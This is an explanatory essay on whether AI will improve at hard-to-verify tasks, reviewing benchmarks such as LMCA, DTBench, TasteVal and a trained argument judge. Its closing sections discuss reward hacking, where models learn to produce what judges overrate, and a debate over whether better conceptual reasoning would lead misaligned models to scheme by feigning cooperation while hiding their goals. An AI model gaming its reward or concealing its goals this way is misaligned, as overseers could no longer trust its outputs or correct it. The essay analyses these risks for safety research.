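Some people go further than Wei and argue that AI is improving only at checkable tasks, so judgement, taste and strategy will hold back everything else. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) replies that this confuses being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks, and that four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them.

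Todd gives examples from several fields. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any task in a benchmark of realistic legal work, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. About 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and these books bring in about 10% of revenue.

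These examples vary in strength as evidence of improvement. Book sales can rise because AI makes books cheap to produce, even if the writing doesn't improve. The quiz result may depend on who took it, since Chakrabarty and colleagues' general and trained readers tended to judge the ordinary models' writing in opposite ways. The legal benchmark is better evidence, though 16% is still a low score.

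Steady improvement at a skill that is hard to check could mean that the skill is delayed or that it has a lower limit. Suppose a checkable skill scored 20 in 2022, 50 in 2024 and 80 in 2026. A hard-to-check skill that lags by two years would score 20 in 2024, 50 in 2026 and 80 in 2028. One that will level off at 60 could also score 20 in 2024 and 50 in 2026, so you couldn't tell them apart from the scores up to 2026.

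Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the standard training techniques still work on harder-to-verify tasks but take longer. That is plausible when checking is slow or noisy, but less convincing when the correct verdict depends on the judge. No amount of training will produce a story ending that satisfies both a reader who wants the lighthouse keeper to drown and one who wants a rescue. But a model can improve by both readers' standards for a long time before it has to choose an ending. It can learn to avoid contradictions and clichés and to make the keeper sound like a person, and then ask the reader which ending they want.

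Taking longer can also cost too much. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of improving performance: using more computing power when the model answers a question, and using more for reinforcement learning beforehand. Matching the gain from 100 times more computing power at the answering stage typically took 10,000 times more in training. Ord argues that such increases were possible only because reinforcement learning started from a very low base, and that they will soon be impractical. Lambert's comparison of DeepSeek R1 with Beam showed that the low base has largely gone.

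Ord's calculation concerns computing power, but hard-to-check tasks add the expense of judging the answers. If a program's judgment costs a hundredth of a cent and a specialist's costs $50, a million judgments cost $100 from the program and $50 million from specialists. A developer who can't afford that has to use a cheaper proxy or hope that gains on checkable tasks carry over. If they carry over only in part, performance on hard-to-check tasks could level off at a lower point.

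Todd answers that a more efficient learning algorithm could change this calculation. Finding one is probably a verifiable task, so Todd thinks it could happen in as little as a year. A developer can train two models with different algorithms and see which learns faster. But the comparison needs some measure of learning, and if every measure is a checkable task, the algorithm that learns faster may be no better at learning to write fiction.

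In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that another condition, "grindability", is just as important as verifiability. A task is grindable if a model can practise it over and over. A lawsuit ends in a verdict that anyone can look up, but it may take two years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with different opening arguments. A coding exercise takes seconds and can be restarted from scratch each time. So a task can have a clear correct answer and still be hard to train on, as with the bison-and-broccoli diet. Jokes have the opposite problem, since a model can write thousands in an hour but whether they are funny depends on the audience. For tasks like the lawsuit, Patel's title suggests a remedy, that AI learn from real work while doing it.

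### Scoring arguments without settling the question

Todd's most direct evidence about a task without a check comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark the nonprofit Redwood Research created to measure conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where evidence is limited, no practical check exists and people have to rely heavily on argument. Philosophy and planning for advanced AI both have many such questions.

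LMCA asks models to rate arguments and scores them on how closely their ratings match those of experts. It has 560 texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. For instance, one person might propose that AI companies should publish all their safety research, and another might object that some of it would help attackers. Experts can judge the strength of that objection without deciding whether the companies should publish.

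According to Epoch AI, the experts use a detailed rubric with seven dimensions, such as strength, correctness and centrality. One of the seven is an overall rating, and the LMCA score is

100 × r

where r is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 when there is no such relation. If the experts rate three arguments 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a model that rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gets a perfect 100, though it is far too generous to the weakest. The score therefore measures how well a model distinguishes better arguments from worse ones, but not whether it is strict enough.

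Cooper and colleagues expect even ideal ratings to score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026, they loosely estimated that scores would start to level off near that limit in about a year. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and projects that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

Matching the experts here mostly means matching Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. The dataset has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so at most 679 arguments have more than one rating. For the other 782 or more, over half of the dataset, the "average" is a single person's rating.

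Cooper and colleagues tested whether others would agree with the ratings. Between four and six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. Where several people rated an argument, they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them. That makes it unlikely that the ratings are just one researcher's whims, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake. A model that noticed a flaw all the raters had missed would lose marks for it, so LMCA can show that a model is catching up with these experts but not that it has overtaken them.

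Redwood's team also built DTBench, a test of decision theory with correct answers. It concerns agents that face near copies of themselves or accurate predictions of their behaviour. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind an open box containing a thousand. Everyone agrees that someone who takes only the closed box gets a million dollars if the predictor is right, but philosophers dispute whether you should leave the thousand behind. Epoch AI explains that DTBench separates these two kinds of question, with 407 that have objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes.

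Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's 407 questions correctly, while the best models remained well below the estimated limit on LMCA. Wei's law predicts this difference, and much of it lies within one subject. But DTBench is also multiple choice, which helps the model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* measured this effect on mathematics and engineering questions by removing the answer options. Scores fell from 69.1 to 62.9 for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3 to 55.6 for the open model Qwen3-235B. Some of the difference between DTBench and LMCA may therefore come from the format.

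A third test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. If a model gives a treaty a 30% chance of passing, it shouldn't give a 40% chance that the treaty will pass and succeed. A program can check this without any information about treaties, so a model could be perfectly consistent and still be badly wrong.

Cooper and colleagues combine the three tests into one index, weighting LMCA at 60% and the other two at 20% each. The index's estimated limit is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024. Because 40% of the index comes from tests with a definite check, a rise in the total needn't mean that models have become better at judging arguments.

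### Measuring research taste by results

Another skill that people often call unverifiable is research taste, the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures part of it without asking anyone's opinion. The model receives a goal, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular job, and designs experiments to learn how to reach it. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the result. Todd explains that a model with better taste finds more informative experiments and reaches the same performance with less computing power.

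Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with 24 recruited experts on eight research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, so if that attempt used 230 hours of computing, the model would need about 100. Models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. At that rate, efficiency would increase sixteenfold in a year.

This is stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in LMCA scores, because the result doesn't depend on what the experts believe. If a model tries an experiment that every expert considers pointless and it works, the model still gets credit on *TasteVal*. Unlike LMCA, the benchmark can therefore measure performance beyond the human level.

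However, *TasteVal* covers only research with a measurable goal that somebody else has chosen. Scientists also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and models did much worse at judging research proposals in *TASTE*. A model can be excellent at finding the most efficient way to reach a goal and still be poor at judging which goals matter, or at least poor at choosing as these researchers would.

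### Training a judge on one kind of task and using it on another

Todd also argues that AI generalises from more verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones. A method called RLLM, from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, depends on that kind of transfer. It has two stages:

1. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model to be a judge that reasons before giving its verdict.
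2. The judge compares several outputs from a second model, and its comparisons become that model's rewards.

A developer can use the judge on tasks without an answer key if what it learned about judging in the first stage still applies. The researchers tested this on mathematics and physics problems and on instruction-following tasks that they class as non-verifiable. RLLM beat both ordinary reward models and rule-based verifiers. Training the judge on outputs from the model it would later grade also worked better than just prompting a judge, even a larger one.

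The result supports Todd, but instruction-following is fairly similar to the checkable tasks. Judging whether a reply did what the user asked takes many of the same habits as checking a solution, such as reading the question carefully and noticing what is missing. Those habits would help less in judging whether a story is gripping.

Transfer between kinds of checkable task is easier to measure. The same researchers trained four small models on problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and sets. The models improved by 7.5 to 17.5 percentage points on a competition with numerical answers, and by about 12 to 25 points on a multiple-choice science test, so they had evidently learned something more general than how to produce those objects. But all these tests reward correct answers to technical problems, so they don't show whether the models would also improve on tasks judged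 by a different criterion.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the spy game, skill carried over between summaries and stories, but not from mathematics to either. Their models were small, and a single experiment can't show that the same would happen in the largest ones. But the result suggests that whether a task is checkable is a poor predictor of transfer. How much the two tasks have in common probably matters more.

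### Safety research that nobody can check

If AI gets better at writing stories, readers can see whether they like the results. Safety research is more worrying, because a convincing but mistaken argument could lead people to trust a dangerous system. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* warns that without a verifiable signal, every reward is a proxy, which makes reward hacking substantially more likely.

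*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with LMCA in which Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, judged arguments that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained judge gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the arguments written by AI, compared with 10% of those written by people. A model trained against this judge could earn high rewards for nonsense, and each update would make similar nonsense more common.

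The difference between AI and human writing has two possible explanations. The judge may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good reasoning. Or the dataset may have exaggerated the problem, because the team filtered the AI-written arguments with judge models, which tends to keep the arguments that judges overrate.

The researchers then trained the judge on expert ratings. It no longer scored any of the worthless arguments 0.9 or higher, and it closed about half of the gap between its original performance and that of Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement held when they reworded the arguments, so the judge hadn't just memorised the wording. In one test, longer training on only 262 arguments roughly halved the judge's ranking errors, so a few hundred verdicts from specialists, rather than a million, can make a judge much better.

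But nobody had yet trained another model against this judge. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when someone does. If the judge's ratings rise during training, the model may have learned either to argue better or to produce what the judge overrates. New experts could rate a sample to check, though the same tricks might work on them. Researchers could also plant known errors in AI-written research and count how many the experts find, as Huang and colleagues did with factual reports. This would show how well the experts detect the planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the ones a model has learned to get past a judge.

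Some people are trying to make AI better at conceptual reasoning despite these difficulties. Cooper and colleagues argue that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, their output might far exceed what people can do unaided. Dealing with AI's risks in time may then depend on models becoming good at this work before they become dangerous in other ways. Much of the work is conceptual, and current training favours tasks with reliable feedback, so Cooper and colleagues want to improve conceptual reasoning selectively.

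In November 2026, williawa, in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argued that this would be a mistake because it could lead to scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goals. williawa thinks that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people want, and that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming. A model with slightly wrong goals may behave well as long as it never thinks hard about them, but a better reasoner might notice that its goals conflict with people's and realise that it would do better to hide this.

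The post that williawa was answering called the effect on scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but predicted that better conceptual reasoning would speed up safety research more than it would speed up scheming. williawa expects the opposite. If weak conceptual reasoning is nearly independent of a model's other abilities, people could keep using models that are excellent at narrower safety work but too unreflective to scheme. Improving the models' conceptual reasoning would shorten the period when people could do this. williawa also doubts that the effort would improve conceptual reasoning much.

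williawa's argument depends on how misaligned current models are. If their goals are close enough to what people want, thinking harder about them should do little harm, and the help with safety research is worth having. If they aren't, better reasoning could make the models more dangerous just as people start to rely on their advice. Higher LMCA scores wouldn't reveal which is true, because a scheming model would also need to know which arguments experts find convincing.
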